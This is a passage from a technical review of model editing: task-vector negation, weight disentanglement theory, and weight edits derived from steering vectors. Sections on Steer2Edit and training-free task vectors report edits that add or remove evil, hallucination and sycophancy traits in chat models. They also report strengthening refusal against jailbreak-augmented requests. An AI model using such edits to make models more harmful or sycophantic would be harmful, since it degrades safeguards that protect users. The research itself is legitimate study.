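and (−B)(−A) is the same matrix. Reversing B alone gives [[−3, 1], [−6, 2]], which is the negated update. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, define LoRA negation this way, keeping A and replacing B with −B. The coefficient needs the same care. Multiplying both factors by 0.5 shrinks the update to a quarter, so an editor who wants half of it should scale only one factor.

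Adding two LoRA files number by number causes a related problem, because

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

and the last two terms belong to neither task. If both files have the same A, a weighted average of the B factors gives exactly the weighted average of the updates. Zhang and colleagues mostly merged files whose A factors started from the same random values. Merging files with different starting values worked slightly less well, and the cross terms are one possible reason.

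They also negated (IA)³, a fine-tuning method that multiplies activations by learned numbers l, all of which start at 1. Fine-tuning changes each number by l − 1, so subtracting that change from 1 gives 2 − l, and a factor of 1.3 becomes 0.7. Using −l instead would flip the sign of the activations.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 toxicity experiment with all three kinds of fine-tuning:

| Method | Toxic texts after toxic training | Toxic texts after negation | Perplexity after negation |
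|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.2% | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| LoRA | 34.3% | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| (IA)³ | 20.5% | 0.9% | 16.92 |

The unedited model produced 5.8% toxic texts at a perplexity of 16.44. LoRA increased toxicity less than full fine-tuning did, but negating its update reduced toxicity more, so an update's effect when added is a poor predictor of its effect when subtracted. Part of the difference may come from using a coefficient of 1 for LoRA and 0.5 for full fine-tuning.

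For Alpaca-LoRA, a chat model, Zhang and colleagues continued training the existing LoRA on toxic answers, then subtracted 0.4 times the difference between the toxic and original versions. Subtracting the whole toxic LoRA would also have removed the model's ability to follow instructions. The share of toxic answers to 100 toxic instructions fell from 20% to 6%. On ordinary instructions, human judges preferred the original model 31% of the time and the edited one 27%, and called the rest ties.

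### Why arithmetic on weights can work

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the first-order approximation for small edits applies:

f(x; θ_pre + λτ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) + λ·τᵀ∇f(x; θ_pre)

where f is the model's output for an input x and ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. If this were exact, the effects of several task vectors would simply add up.

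In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this explanation by replacing CLIP with its first-order expansion and applying the same task vectors. When they added all eight vectors to ViT-L/14, average accuracy was 85.1% in the real network but 75.2% in the linear version, so addition relies partly on nonlinear effects. Negation worked better in the linear version, where target accuracy fell to 12.1%, compared with 18.0% in the real network. It fell to 7.9% when they also fine-tuned the linear version. In each case they subtracted as much as they could while keeping at least 95% of the control accuracy.

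They concluded that arithmetic needs a different property, which they call weight disentanglement. It holds if, for task vectors τ_1, τ_2, … with coefficients λ_1, λ_2, …,

f(x; θ_pre + Σ λ_s·τ_s) = f(x; θ_pre + λ_t·τ_t) when x belongs to task t

and the output equals f(x; θ_pre) when x belongs to none of the tasks. Each vector then affects only its own inputs, though it can affect them in a nonlinear way. To measure departures from this, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often a model's prediction on one task changed when they added the vector of another. In CLIP such changes were rare near the pretrained weights and became common once the coefficients passed 1. Randomly initialized networks lacked the property, so it must arise in pretraining.

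Linearity doesn't guarantee disentanglement. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, point out that a linear model also needs τᵀ∇f(x) to be zero for every input x from the other tasks. Where it isn't zero, the sign of the edit doesn't help. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, show that the squared change in a linear model's output on another task is

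λ²·‖Jτ‖²

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs. Suppose that adding τ raises some unrelated score by 0.3. Subtracting τ lowers it by 0.3, and the squared change is 0.09 either way. Doubling λ makes it 0.36. The intended effect reverses with the sign, but the side effects stay the same size. Porrello and colleagues reduce them by penalizing this quantity during fine-tuning. They estimate it from averages of layer inputs and output gradients, much like those Merullo and colleagues used to find low-curvature pieces, so nobody needs to share the other tasks' data.

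Iurada and colleagues reduce side effects by fine-tuning only the 1% to 10% of weights to which the model's output is least sensitive. These updates were enough to learn a task, and subtracting them lowered ViT-L/14's target accuracy from 65.5% to 10.7%, with control accuracy at 73.6%. Subtracting ordinary task vectors lowered target accuracy only to 20.6%. In a separate test, they zeroed the least sensitive 10% of weights, chosen with data from one task, and the models kept their accuracy on all the tasks. A likely reason that signed updates had a much larger effect than zeroing a similar group of weights is that fine-tuning sets the signs so that many tiny effects add up, whereas zeroing changes each weight in a direction unrelated to the task.

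Language tasks were harder to negate. In T5-Large, ordinary negation lowered target accuracy only from 51.7% to 41.5%, and the sparse method lowered it to 37.2%. Most of the other methods tested also left it above 41%. The success in reducing GPT-2's toxicity may not extend to other language skills.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, trace disentanglement to models that use separate internal features for separate tasks. They prove, again under the first-order approximation, that such separation is sufficient. Since they can't enforce it directly, they add a penalty

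‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

during fine-tuning, which pushes the columns of each update toward length 1 and right angles to one another. Task vectors for different tasks also became more nearly perpendicular.

The penalty's benefit for negation varied with the fine-tuning method. On ViT-L/14, it lowered target accuracy after negation from 24.9% to 14.7% when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention blocks, from 18.1% to 16.3% when they fine-tuned everything, and not at all (8.4% both times) with the linear version. The largest gain may overstate the penalty's effect, because the model without it had slightly higher control accuracy (76.4% versus 75.4%), and subtracting more of the plain vector might have closed part of the gap.

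### Which sign the theory prescribes

These arguments rely on a linear approximation, but *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a nonlinear transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task is a yes-or-no question with a pattern vector μ of length 1. An input contains some tokens equal to μ, some equal to −μ and others that are irrelevant, and the answer is yes if μ outnumbers −μ.

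For two tasks, let α = μ₁ᵀμ₂. Related tasks have a positive α, unrelated tasks have α = 0, and opposed tasks have a negative α. The edited model is

θ_pre + τ₁ + λτ₂

and the theorems give values of λ that are sufficient for two goals.

| Tasks | To do well on both | To fail task 2 but keep task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Related (α > 0) | λ ≥ 1 − α + β | 0 ≤ λ ≤ c/2, if α < 1 − c |
| Unrelated (α = 0) | λ ≥ 1 + β | λ ≤ 0 |
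| Opposed (α < 0) | No suitable λ | λ negative, from about −1/α² to just below 0 |

Here c is a positive constant, β is a small error term, and the −1/α² limit holds up to a constant factor. The error on task 1 can grow by |λ|·β, so |λ| can't be too large.

The guarantees also require thorough fine-tuning. For an error of order ε, the batch size must be at least of order log(M)/ε², where M is the number of irrelevant token patterns. The step size η must stay below a constant, and the number of steps must be at least of order 1/(η·δ²), where δ is the average share of tokens that carry the correct pattern. The network needs at least on the order of M²·log(M) neurons.

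The theorem supports subtracting τ₂ when the tasks are unrelated or opposed, but it doesn't prescribe a negative coefficient when they are related, because subtracting τ₂ would also damage task 1. The safe choice in that case is to add little or none of τ₂, and even that works only if the tasks aren't too similar.

The theorem does not cover forgetting a skill that the model learned in pretraining. It assumes random starting weights, so the model has no skill at task 2 until someone adds τ₂. This is why λ = 0 counts as successful unlearning in two of the three cases.

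Li and colleagues tested the predictions on images of colored digits, where the model had to classify each digit as odd or even. In task 1, 95% of odd digits and 5% of even digits were red. They varied the colors in task 2 and searched for the λ that gave the largest gap in accuracy between the two tasks.

| Tasks | Odd digits that are red in task 2 | Best λ for unlearning | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
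|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 90% | 0.0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Unrelated | 50% | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Opposed | 5% | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

The signs match the theory, and no value of λ could make the model unlearn the related task. But a model that ignored the digits and answered "odd" for red and "even" for green would score 95% on task 1 and 90%, 50% and 5% on the three versions of task 2. All the selected models came within a point of these scores. The model that scored about 5% is therefore probably still detecting color very well and applying the rule from task 1, rather than forgetting.

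A second experiment, with the language model Phi-1.5, did involve a skill that the starting model had. Li and colleagues trained the model on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book (λ = −1). A score for how closely the model's text matched each book fell by 37% for the first Harry Potter book, 35% for the second and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. With a LoRA task vector, the drops were 36%, 24% and 14%. Negation also affected the related book, as the theory suggests, and to a lesser extent the unrelated novel.

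### Splitting a task vector before subtracting it

If a task vector also contains knowledge that other tasks need, an editor can try to take that part out before subtracting the rest. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, do this with a projection. For each matrix in the model, the method has four steps:

1. Collect updates ΔW₁, ΔW₂, … from models fine-tuned on different data, and build the projector P_i onto the output directions of each one.
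2. Multiply the projectors together. A direction that all the updates share passes through unchanged, with an eigenvalue of 1, while a direction missing from any of them shrinks.
3. Treat directions with eigenvalues above 0.85 as shared, and build a projector P from them.
4. Split the update into a shared part P·ΔW and a unique part (I − P)·ΔW.

The unique part is computed with the same kind of projection that can remove a subspace from an update, but here the editor then subtracts what remains from the pretrained weights. The method needs updates of limited rank because if every update spanned the whole output space, each projector would be the identity and everything would count as shared.

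Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on two sets of toxic text. They then removed the part of each toxic update that it shared with seven other fine-tuned versions of the model, whose training data included physics texts and general instructions. The table gives toxicity on two benchmarks (lower is better) and average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and reasoning. The last row has two accuracies because Damirchi and colleagues tested a separate edit for each benchmark.

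| Edit | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Control accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9% |
| Subtract the whole task vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5% |
| Subtract only the unique part | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2% and 34.7% |

Subtracting the update without its shared part removed far more toxicity than subtracting all of it. According to Damirchi and colleagues, the shared part had prevented the plain method from reducing toxicity while preserving other abilities. Leaving it out lets an editor use a larger negative coefficient, and the researchers tried values as far as −5. The improvement therefore comes from changes in both the edit's directions and its size, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

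Their other tests do support the choice of directions. Control accuracy fell fastest when they used only two task vectors to find the shared part, and more slowly as they added more. It also fell sharply when they set the eigenvalue threshold too high, which left shared directions in the part they subtracted. In image classification, they combined vectors from other tasks to improve CLIP on a task whose own vector they had left out. Shared parts alone gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, whole vectors 58.3% and unique parts 55.3%. The shared parts evidently contain knowledge that carries over to new tasks, so subtracting them should harm other tasks too.

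### Negation and feature editing in protein models

Subtracting a task vector changes the weights once, while other methods change a model's activations as it runs. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives conditions under which the two kinds of edit are equivalent to first order, but finds that they play complementary roles.

*Where to Edit?* compares task negation with feature editing in protein language models, which generate sequences of amino acids instead of words. Feature editing strengthens or weakens features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features. Both methods were tested on three models (ESM3, ProGen2-Large and ProLLaMA) and six properties of the generated proteins: net charge, hydrophobicity, aromaticity, instability, molecular weight and isoelectric point (the acidity at which a protein has no net charge).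 Negation gave better control of some properties and feature editing of others, and the results were somewhat consistent across the three models. Success with one property would therefore have been a poor reason to prefer either method for the rest.

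## Turning steering vectors into weight edits

A task vector requires a fine-tuned copy of the model for every behavior an editor wants to change. A steering vector requires no training, but it only describes a shift in activations, and many different weight changes could produce a similar shift. To turn the vector into a weight edit, an editor still has to choose which matrices to change, which inputs should trigger the change, and the sign and size of the edit.

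### Which steering rules fold into the weights exactly

An editor can build a constant steering vector into a layer's bias. In *WAQS*, Zhu and Khalili (2026) work out which other steering rules can be built into the weights exactly. They use a function f(x) to score how strongly an activation x expresses a concept, and steer by adding a multiple of its gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. An editor can fold this rule into the preceding layer only if the steered activation has the form Mx + b. They prove that, for a smooth score, this requires f to be a polynomial of degree two or less. A linear score wᵀx has the constant gradient w, which goes into the bias. A quadratic score has a gradient that depends on x, so the preceding layer's weight matrix W becomes MW.

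Removing a direction is one of the quadratic cases. Let f(x) = ½(uᵀx)², half the squared component of x along the unit vector u. Its gradient is u·uᵀx, and subtracting this from x removes the component. Removal lowers the square, which is 9 whether the component is 3 or −3, so both values move to zero. Steering against u lowers the component itself, which moves 3 toward zero but −3 further away from it.

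### Earlier edits to selected heads and to every layer

*ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) used removal to improve reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models made more mistakes when their reasoning was very short. The researchers computed a steering vector from the difference between reasoning of over 1,000 tokens and under 100. They then ranked the attention heads by how strongly each one's output pushed the model toward short reasoning, and projected that direction out of the output matrices of the top 2%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 82.3% to 89.0%. Among the 5% of answers with the shortest reasoning, it rose from 88.9% to 97.1%.

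Removal deletes a head's contribution along a direction whether it is positive or negative, so the effect of the edit depended on which heads were chosen. The contributions of all the edited heads favored short reasoning, so setting them to zero moved the total toward longer reasoning. Removing the same direction from every head would also have deleted the contributions that favored longer reasoning. An edit can also reverse contributions instead of setting them to zero. In *Keel* (2026), an AI model editing a small vision-language model did this to four heads (c = 2 in the removal formula). The share of answers cut off for endless repetition fell from 25.0% to 13.3% with removal and to 7.1% with reversal.

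Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, made an additive edit instead, to strengthen refusal. They changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream, using the same coefficient for all of them:

W' = W + α·ŝ·w̄ᵀ

Here ŝ is the unit vector for refusal and w̄ is the average of W's rows. For an input x, w̄ᵀx is the average entry of the output Wx. The edit therefore pushes the output toward refusal when that average is positive and away from refusal when it is negative, and the formula doesn't guarantee either sign. Even so, all nine chat models tested refused more harmful requests after the edit. Yi-6B-Chat improved the most, from 81.3% to 99.5%. Compliance with harmless requests fell the most in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

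### How Steer2Edit chooses directions and strengths

Steer2Edit, the method of Sun and colleagues, gives each attention head and each MLP neuron its own signed strength. Let W be the output matrix of one head (or the single column that belongs to a neuron), and let v be the steering vector for that layer's attention or MLP block. The edit has the form ΔW = λ·v̂·k̂ᵀ, and the method chooses its parts in this order:

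1. The output direction is v̂ = v/‖v‖. Any other choice would also change the output in directions perpendicular to v.
2. The input direction is k̂ = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖, as in removal.
3. The strength λ depends on a score g = cos(v, Wμ), where μ is the head's average input. The score is positive if the head's average output points toward v and negative if it points away.

A cosine ignores the length of Wμ, which varies a lot between layers. To turn the scores into strengths, Sun and colleagues choose the λ values for all heads and neurons that maximize

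Σ g_i·λ_i − ρ·(α·Σ|λ_i| + ½(1 − α)·Σλ_i²)

The first sum rewards strengths that agree with the scores. The penalty on |λ_i| sets weak ones to exactly zero, and the penalty on λ_i² keeps the others from growing too large. Here α sets the balance between the two penalties and is not the coefficient of an update. The solution is a rule called soft thresholding:

λ = sign(g)·max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

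With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the threshold ρα is 0.1 and the denominator is also 0.1. A score of 0.5 gives λ = 4, a score of −0.3 gives λ = −2, and a score of 0.05 gives λ = 0. The method requires no training, but the editor still has to search for good values of α and ρ, with separate values of ρ for heads and neurons.

### Steer2Edit as a rescaled removal

Substituting k̂ᵀ = v̂ᵀW/‖Wᵀv̂‖ into the edit gives

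ΔW = (λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖)·v̂·v̂ᵀ·W

This update is the matrix that removal subtracts, multiplied by λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖, which differs for each head. It scales the head's output along v̂ by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖. Removal is the case where λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ equals −1.

The same λ can therefore have very different effects. A strength of −2 halves the contribution of a head with ‖Wᵀv̂‖ = 4, but reverses the contribution of a head with ‖Wᵀv̂‖ = 1. The sign is more predictable. For the average input, the shift along v̂ is

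λ·(v̂ᵀWμ)/‖Wᵀv̂‖

and λ has the same sign as v̂ᵀWμ, so the shift is never negative. Strengthening a head that writes toward v and weakening one that writes against it both raise the total along v̂.

Suppose two heads contribute +3 and −2 along v̂ on average, and their values of ‖Wᵀv̂‖ are 8 and 4. Using λ = 4 for the first head and λ = −2 for the second multiplies their contributions by 1.5 and 0.5, respectively.

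| Edit | Head A | Head B | Total along v̂ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Removal from both heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Multiply by 1.5 and 0.5 | 4.5 | −1 | 3.5 | 20 |
| Multiply by 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | −1.5 | 20 |

Removal uses four times as much energy as either rescaling but moves the total by only 1, because its changes of −3 and +2 mostly cancel. Swapping the two factors reverses the sign of both updates, so the total moves by −2.5 instead of +2.5, with the same directions and energy.

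An editor who computed v with the wrong sign would get the swapped version, because replacing v with −v reverses every score and therefore every λ.

Like removal, Steer2Edit has no effect on an input for which the head writes nothing along v̂.

### What Steer2Edit changed in practice

Sun and colleagues tested the method on refusal, truthfulness and reasoning length. They measured refusal with harmful requests that had added text designed to get past a model's safeguards. The table compares Steer2Edit with ordinary steering at the strength that gave the most refusals. Accuracy is the average over tests of math, code and common sense.

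| Model and edit | Harmful requests refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, unedited | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| Llama-2-70B, steering | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| Llama-2-70B, Steer2Edit | 97.0% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unedited | 73.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, steering | 85.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Steer2Edit | 98.2% | 76.0% |

The edit reduced Llama-2-70B's accuracy by almost a third but barely reduced the Qwen model's. In Llama-2-7B, Steer2Edit raised refusals of harmful requests from 49.9% to 88.1%, and refusals of a set of harmless prompts that sound risky from 60.1% to 66.4%. Steering at a strength that caused about as many false refusals (65.8%) raised refusals of harmful requests to only 60.5%.

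These comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from signed strengths, since Steer2Edit also edits different places in the model. Two finer-grained steering methods, which pick individual heads or activations, came closer to Steer2Edit's results on Llama-2-7B. With one of them, AUSteer, the model refused 77.2% of harmful requests and had 30.2% accuracy, compared with 88.2% and 28.0% with Steer2Edit. Sun and colleagues note that each method chose its own heads or neurons, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the edit's form either.

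Edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while shortening the model's reasoning required small edits to many MLP neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, most of the truthfulness edits had a negative λ, so the method mainly weakened heads whose outputs pushed the model toward false answers.

### Testing each part of the formula

Sun and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time and averaged the results over six models, two for each behavior. The behavior score in the table runs from 0 to 1. For reasoning length, the score compares each variant's length with the full method's.

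| Variant | Behavior | Accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.786 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| k is the average input μ | 0.761 | 0.406 | 0.309 |
| k is the top input singular vector of W | 0.589 | 0.592 | 0.349 |
| Score g is not divided by output length | 0.413 | 0.094 | 0.039 |
| Hard cutoff, same number of edits | 0.606 | 0.447 | 0.271 |
| No sparsity penalty (α = 0) | 0.350 | 0.217 | 0.076 |

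All the variants move outputs along v̂, so the output direction can't explain the differences. Changing how the method allocates strength did the most damage. Without the division by output length, layers with large outputs received most of the edit, and Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 21 tokens and answered 0.13% of questions correctly. Dropping the sparsity penalty spread the edit over many more heads and neurons, so its result reflects both where the edit went and how strong it was. The hard cutoff better isolates the effect of size because it edits as many heads and neurons as the full method, and it lowered the product by over a third.

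Some models did not follow the averages. In OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, the hard cutoff did slightly better than soft thresholding. In Gemma-2-2B, the singular-vector variant had a better product than the full method.

The two variants that change k may also change the sign of the edit. In the full method, λ and k̂ᵀμ always have the same sign, so the edit moves the average output toward v. If k is μ, then kᵀμ is positive for every head, so the edit moves the average output of any head with a negative λ further from v. If k is a singular vector, the sign of kᵀμ is arbitrary, because both v₁ and −v₁ are valid results of a singular value decomposition. If Sun and colleagues applied these definitions as written, the edits to some heads would have counteracted the edits to others. That would fit the result in Llama-3-8B, where the singular-vector variant left truthfulness at 39.6%, about the same as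 the unedited model's 40.3%. The ablations don't directly test the effect of sign, because no variant reverses the signs while keeping the sizes the same.

### Training-Free Task Vectors

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, wanted edits that an editor can add, subtract and combine like task vectors. Let W = Σ σ_i·u_i·v_iᵀ be the singular value decomposition of a matrix, μ its average input and s̄ the steering vector scaled to length 1. The edit is

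W' = W + α·s̄·qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μᵀv_i)·σ_i·v_i

and α is the coefficient. The formula has three useful properties.

For the average input μ, the edit shifts the output by α·(qᵀμ)·s̄. The sign term in q makes qᵀμ equal to Σ σ_i·|μᵀv_i|, which can't be negative. Suppose the singular values are 2 and 1, and μ has projections of −3 and 1 onto the two input singular vectors. Without the sign term, qᵀμ would be 2·(−3) + 1·1 = −5, so a positive α would weaken the trait. The sign term changes this to 2·3 + 1·1 = 7. It also makes the edit the same whether the decomposition returns v_i or −v_i. For inputs other than μ, the product with q can still be negative. With the same edit, it is −5 for an input with projections of 3 and 1.

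The singular vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so ‖q‖² is the sum of the σ_i², which equals the sum of W's squared entries. The energy of the edit is α² times that sum. At α = 0.05, it is 0.25% of the sum, however large W's weights are.

The update is linear in s̄ because q doesn't depend on s̄, so adding the updates for two steering vectors gives the same result as building one update from their sum. This is exact only if both use the same μ. Perin and colleagues estimated μ separately for each trait, so their sums are approximate. Steer2Edit's update isn't linear, because v̂ appears twice in v̂·v̂ᵀ·W and the thresholding is also nonlinear.

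Unlike Steer2Edit, this edit can also make W write along s̄ even if it never did so before.

### Adding and subtracting the same update

Perin and colleagues tested the traits evil, hallucination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They built each steering vector from answers to 20 questions, asked with instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They then edited only the attention output matrices, mostly in the middle layers. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest trait score among those with a coherence score of at least 70.

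The comparison included ordinary steering, Steer2Edit and two methods that need fine-tuning: the usual task vector and contrastive weight steering. Contrastive weight steering uses the difference between a model fine-tuned on answers that show the trait and one fine-tuned on answers that avoid it. Each cell in the table gives the trait score, with GSM8K accuracy in parentheses.

| Trait to add | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
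|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.0 (77.1) | 14.1 (75.8) | 26.7 (74.9) | 63.3 (76.4) | 95.6 (60.0) | 90.7 (74.5) |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.0 (77.1) | 61.5 (73.1) | 89.3 (76.3) | 98.6 (73.4) | 94.5 (76.4) | 99.1 (36.1) |
| Llama, sycophancy | 3.6 (77.1) | 63.9 (75.4) | 81.4 (73.8) | 94.6 (74.5) | 89.6 (76.0) | 87.1 (77.4) |
| Qwen, evil | 0.0 (78.5) | 8.6 (78.3) | 5.0 (53.5) | 62.0 (79.5) | 74.5 (74.3) | 65.6 (76.7) |
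| Qwen, hallucination | 11.5 (78.5) | 89.0 (71.6) | 94.2 (76.6) | 99.8 (74.2) | 74.0 (79.5) | 100.0 (63.8) |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.4 (78.5) | 90.5 (75.7) | 50.4 (72.0) | 89.8 (77.5) | 60.1 (78.2) | 91.0 (63.8) |

Among the methods without fine-tuning, the new edit gave the highest trait score in five of the six cases. Its lead was largest for evil, a trait the unedited models never showed. Steer2Edit may have done poorly there because it can't add what a head doesn't already write, though Perin and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They also searched only a coarse grid of 125 Steer2Edit settings and didn't run the finer search that Sun and colleagues used. There was little room to strengthen the evil edits, since coherence had already fallen to 70.6 in Llama and 70.9 in Qwen.

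To test suppression, Perin and colleagues reused the settings from the addition test and multiplied every update or steering vector by −1. They then instructed the models to show the trait, which is why the unedited models scored high.

| Trait to suppress | Unedited | Steering | Steer2Edit | Training-free task vector | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 (77.1) | 58.7 (74.9) | 0.1 (77.1) | 0.5 (76.7) | 8.6 (75.9) | 1.6 (77.2) |
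| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 (77.1) | 79.1 (77.3) | 5.3 (75.4) | 1.9 (78.5) | 26.0 (75.6) | 3.3 (0.3) |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 (77.1) | 53.7 (76.3) | 5.3 (72.8) | 14.6 (77.0) | 32.3 (76.7) | 24.9 (77.6) |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 (78.5) | 12.8 (78.3) | 0.0 (75.7) | 0.2 (77.6) | 24.5 (79.7) | 0.0 (15.7) |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 (78.5) | 38.6 (74.3) | 34.3 (0.8) | 0.1 (72.6) | 33.7 (76.7) | 0.0 (74.6) |
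| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 (78.5) | 10.9 (75.6) | 3.7 (72.7) | 3.1 (78.7) | 10.5 (79.8) | 5.8 (80.4) |

With both signs, every method moved every trait in the intended direction. The positive and negative versions differ only in sign, so for these edits the sign determined whether the trait became stronger or weaker.

The side effects were much less symmetric. Contrastive weight steering lowered Qwen's GSM8K accuracy by less than 2 points when it added evil, but to 15.7% when it subtracted evil. In Llama, subtracting hallucination left GSM8K accuracy at 0.30%, although accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was still 64.2%. The model may have lost the ability to write out a solution but kept most of its general knowledge. Steer2Edit, which doesn't use fine-tuning, also did more damage when subtracting. Adding hallucination to Qwen lowered GSM8K accuracy by 2 points,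 but subtracting it lowered GSM8K accuracy to 0.80%, MMLU to 24.1% (about the level of guessing), and coherence to 0.09. In other cases, subtracting a trait did less harm than adding it. Contrastive weight steering lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 15 points when it added sycophancy, but raised it slightly when it subtracted sycophancy.

Adding and subtracting an update have opposite effects to first order, but large edits can break this symmetry, and the way Perin and colleagues chose coefficients may have made the differences worse. They checked coherence when choosing the positive coefficients but didn't retune the negative ones, so a coefficient that barely preserves coherence when the update is added could badly damage it when the update is subtracted. An editor who wants to suppress a trait should therefore tune the coefficient on the negative edit.

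### Combining edits

To suppress several traits at once, Perin and colleagues added up the negative updates. The table shows all three combined in Llama.

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Steering | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 0.5 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 39.3% | 32.3% |
| Training-free task vectors | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4% | 79.2% |
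| Task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6% | 32.9% |
| Contrastive weight steering | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.4% | 1.5% |

The training-free task vectors combined best, but coherence on the sycophancy questions fell to 61.1, below the limit of 70 used for single edits. Part of the drop in sycophancy may therefore reflect worse answers. Ordinary task vectors interfered with one another. Subtracting only the hallucination vector lowered the hallucination score to 26.0, but subtracting all three left it at 44.7.

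The edits also affected traits other than their targets. In Llama, the hallucination edit alone cut the evil score from 95.4 to 26.2. In Qwen, it cut the evil score to almost zero and the sycophancy score to 6.6. That left little for the other two edits to reduce, so the Qwen results are a weak test of whether the edits' effects add up. Combining all three edits in Qwen lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 69.6%, while combined steering lowered it to 6.2% and combined Steer2Edit edits lowered it to 3.7%.

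### Other tests and other models

Because the steering vectors and the average input μ came from the same kind of questions as the main tests, Perin and colleagues also used existing benchmarks for moral judgment, common misconceptions and agreement with a user's stated opinions. In Llama, 11 of 12 scores moved in the expected direction. Adding the evil update lowered accuracy on the moral judgment test from 50.1% to 45.7%, and subtracting it raised accuracy to 55.5%. In Qwen, 10 of 12 scores moved as expected, but adding and subtracting an update did not always change the score by similar amounts. Adding the hallucination update lowered accuracy on the misconceptions test from 48.0% to 28.3%, while subtracting it raised accuracy only to 52.8%. Both exceptions in Qwen were on the test of agreement with political opinions, where the two signs of the update gave 78.4% and 80.3%, compared with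 80.1% for the unedited model.

Adding the updates also raised the evil score from near zero to 84.0 in Gemma-4-E2B and 68.5 in Ministral-3-14B. A humor update raised the humor score from almost zero to 79.2 in Llama and 88.4 in Qwen, with almost no change in GSM8K accuracy.

In Llama, edits to the MLP matrices changed the traits less and hurt coherence more than edits to the attention output matrices. Edits to the middle layers changed the traits most, and edits to the early layers reduced MMLU accuracy most. When Perin and colleagues compared their edit with ordinary steering at the same layer and over the same range of coefficients, the edit still preserved more MMLU accuracy for a given trait score. They attribute this advantage to building the change into the weights. But equal coefficients don't produce equal shifts, because steering adds a fixed vector while the weight edit adds α·(qᵀx)·s̄,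 which varies with the input. They also didn't run an ablation without the sign term, so their support for including it is algebraic rather than experimental.

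## Signs and sizes of the individual entries of an update

Multiplying an update by −1 reverses all its entries, and in the tests by Perin and colleagues this decided whether a trait became stronger or weaker. An update to a large model has billions of entries, each the change to one weight, and an editor can also flip only some of them. Suppose 1,000 entries each add 0.001 to some score, so the whole update adds 1. Negating the update changes the score by −1 instead, while flipping 100 entries changes it by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A model can therefore depend heavily on the sign of an update but hardly at all on the sign of any one entry. Even so, research on pruning, merging and compressing networks seemed for several years to show that the individual signs were what mattered.

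### Signs in pruned networks

The idea goes back to an experiment in which Frankle and Carbin trained small networks, set the smallest weights to zero, reset the other weights to their initial values, and trained again. The pruned networks learned well from those initial values but poorly from new random ones.

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) investigated which property of the starting values mattered. It tested three replacements: new random values, the old values shuffled, and the same size for every weight in a layer. None worked as well as the original values, but all three worked better when each weight kept its original sign. With the signs kept, even the constant size did consistently well.

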